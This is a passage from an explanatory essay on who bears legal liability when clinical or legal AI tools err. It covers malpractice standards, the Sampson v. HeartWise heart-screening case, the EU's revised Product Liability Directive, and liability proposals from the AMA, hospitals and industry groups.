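A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. Neither following a wrong AI recommendation nor rejecting a correct one proves negligence by itself, because a reasonable doctor might have done the same.

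In *JAMA* in 2019, Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that this standard encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. A doctor who gives the usual treatment is fairly safe, while one who departs from it on a tool's advice takes a legal risk. The AMA's *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely* describes a training module that similarly advises doctors to keep to the established standard of care and use AI mostly as a confirmatory, assistive or exploratory tool. This is prudent for doctors, but it gives up much of AI's benefit for patients whose best treatment is not the usual one.

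The standard can also change as more doctors use AI. An opinion piece in KevinMD (2026) argues that overseeing AI is increasingly part of what a prudent psychiatrist does. If juries come to agree, a doctor could be negligent for supervising a tool badly even when her own medical reasoning was sound.

Jurors may judge doctors harshly for disagreeing with software. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked laypeople to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with about 73% when an AI tool had caught the bleed. This gives radiologists another reason to follow an AI tool's alerts, even false ones, so making users liable can encourage them to defer to the tool instead of checking it carefully.

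Hospitals generally have to pay for their employees' negligence, and in many states they can also be liable for their own carelessness in choosing or maintaining equipment. A hospital that ignored repeated reports of a tool's errors would have a weak defense, even if a doctor had approved each recommendation.

Product liability law lets an injured person sue a product's maker over a defective design or an inadequate warning. According to Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, as reported by Medical Brief, patients may struggle to get information about how the AI works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the bad outcome. Causation is especially hard to prove when a doctor made the final decision.

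The *learned intermediary doctrine* gives makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices another defense. Under it, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor doesn't have to warn the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risks for that person. If courts apply the doctrine to AI, a vendor could defend itself by showing that it told doctors about the tool's limits. The doctrine makes less sense for an AI output that the doctor can't evaluate than for a drug with a known side effect, and it doesn't excuse a defective design.

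Lawyers' clients have even less chance of recovering damages from the vendor. American product liability law mostly covers physical injury and property damage, and a lost lawsuit usually costs the client only money. The client can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but generally has to prove that the case would have gone better without the mistake. A client with weak claims, as the Eleventh Circuit thought the aviation workers had, would probably recover nothing. Because lawyers who fail to check AI output often won't have to pay damages, court sanctions and professional discipline are more important in law than in medicine.

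### A heart screening that nobody read

Vendors have been sued over software that professionals use, though the clearest examples predate today's AI. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that the design of hospital order-entry software had contributed to a patient's brain injury. An Alabama case better shows how no party can end up being held responsible.

Josh Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic for heart screening in 2015, after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a program licensed from HeartWise. According to the court opinion on Justia, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, clinic staff took measurements from an ultrasound and sent them to HeartWise, whose software reported that they were normal. A nurse practitioner went through the report with him. His mother testified that he asked whether he was healthy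 and could get on with his life, and that the nurse said yes. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition.

HeartWise's representative testified that no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic, because judging patients was the clinic's job. One of the clinic's doctors testified that he had reviewed the report, but that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. Each party could point to a step that another had performed or was supposed to perform.

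Bettelheim describes only part of the outcome in writing that the developer escaped liability because its license agreement left medical decisions to doctors. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons, but it revived a fraud claim over how the company had described its program. The court found substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on those descriptions. HeartWise's brochure had advertised that its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors, because the lower court had never properly considered them.

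The decision suggests that a vendor that leaves medical judgment to doctors by contract may still have to answer for what it promises patients. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The Alabama court reached that conclusion only in part.

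### Europe's new product liability rules

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It will apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

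The directive also addresses most of the obstacles that Cohen describes. Once a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

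A doctor's failure to catch the error doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards under national law, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them to settle that dispute. A contract also can't limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. These rules largely spare patients the difficulty of identifying one responsible party, and that difficulty is among the better reasons for placing the whole duty on the doctor.

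Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that their product wasn't defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, which depends partly on its instructions and intended users. A manufacturer could argue that nobody should expect perfect answers from a tool sold to specialists with a published error rate and an instruction to verify its output. European courts will have to decide how much such an instruction protects the manufacturer if the specialist couldn't realistically follow it.

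The directive will do little for lawyers' clients. It covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. A client who loses a contract dispute because of a fabricated citation will still have to seek compensation from the lawyer.

### What doctors, hospitals and businesses want

*GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper about generative AI devices. The AMA published a liability framework on October 29 and called for legislation in November.

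| Group | Who would do or pay more under its proposals | What its members stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| AMA, for physicians | Vendors, and institutions that require doctors to use a tool | Fewer malpractice claims |
| Hospitals | Vendors, which would monitor how their tools perform | Lower monitoring costs |
| AdvaMed, for device makers | Nobody in particular, since the FDA would keep its current approach | No costly new monitoring duties |
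| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, for businesses | Vendors of riskier tools, with human review counting as a safeguard | Lighter requirements for tools that a professional reviews |

Each group would mostly keep its own members' duties the same or reduce them. That is a reason to ask what evidence supports each argument, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

The AMA's framework gives physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). It also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Calabresi's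 reasoning supports this criticism, because a vendor has less reason to prevent errors it could fix cheaply if a clause makes the hospital cover the vendor's losses.

The November policy goes further. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Vendors would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product.

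The insurance and disclosure proposals are the strongest. Insurance would make injured patients more likely to be paid, even by a small company, and insurers have their own reasons to ask for test results before setting a price. Disclosing performance data would help hospitals choose tools and doctors know where to look for mistakes.

The proposed shield for physicians depends on their using a tool as intended, and vendors decide what that means. In its terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI tells clinicians that they should always verify the information. A doctor who missed an error might therefore not have used the product as intended, and could lose the protection when she needs it. But protecting any doctor who had glanced at the output would give doctors less reason to check for errors they can easily catch. A better version would protect a doctor who could not reasonably have spotted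 the error, and leave her responsible for one that a quick look at the patient would have revealed.

Institutions could also easily avoid responsibility for *required* use. A hospital, for example, could make a tool optional but schedule appointments so tightly that doctors can't keep up without it.

Provider groups told the FDA that makers should be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Hospitals generally want vendors to monitor the tools as well, arguing that flaws are hard to identify because it is unclear how the tools work. This argument is convincing for tests before sale but less so for monitoring afterwards. A hospital can count how often its sepsis alerts were wrong without understanding the model,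 and it has data on patient outcomes that the vendor may lack.

Small hospitals may not have the staff to do this. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, raised the problem in a December 2025 letter to the FDA. It asked the agency to focus oversight after deployment on higher-risk devices and to address gaps in infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7. Vendors could do the analysis for hospitals that can't, as long as the hospitals send them the outcomes.

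The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues in its letter to the FDA that the agency should consider the whole path from an output to a clinical decision, including whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that person is. The Chamber represents device makers, AI model companies and health systems. It also asks the FDA to test products on specific clinical tasks instead of broad "competency", and warns that sharp lines between risk categories would give companies a reason to design products around them.

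The Chamber is right that review by a qualified person can reduce risk, but a reviewer's qualifications don't show how many errors she catches. The FDA could avoid the mistake Green describes by giving credit for human review only when the manufacturer has tested clinicians on the product's actual errors and reported how many they caught.
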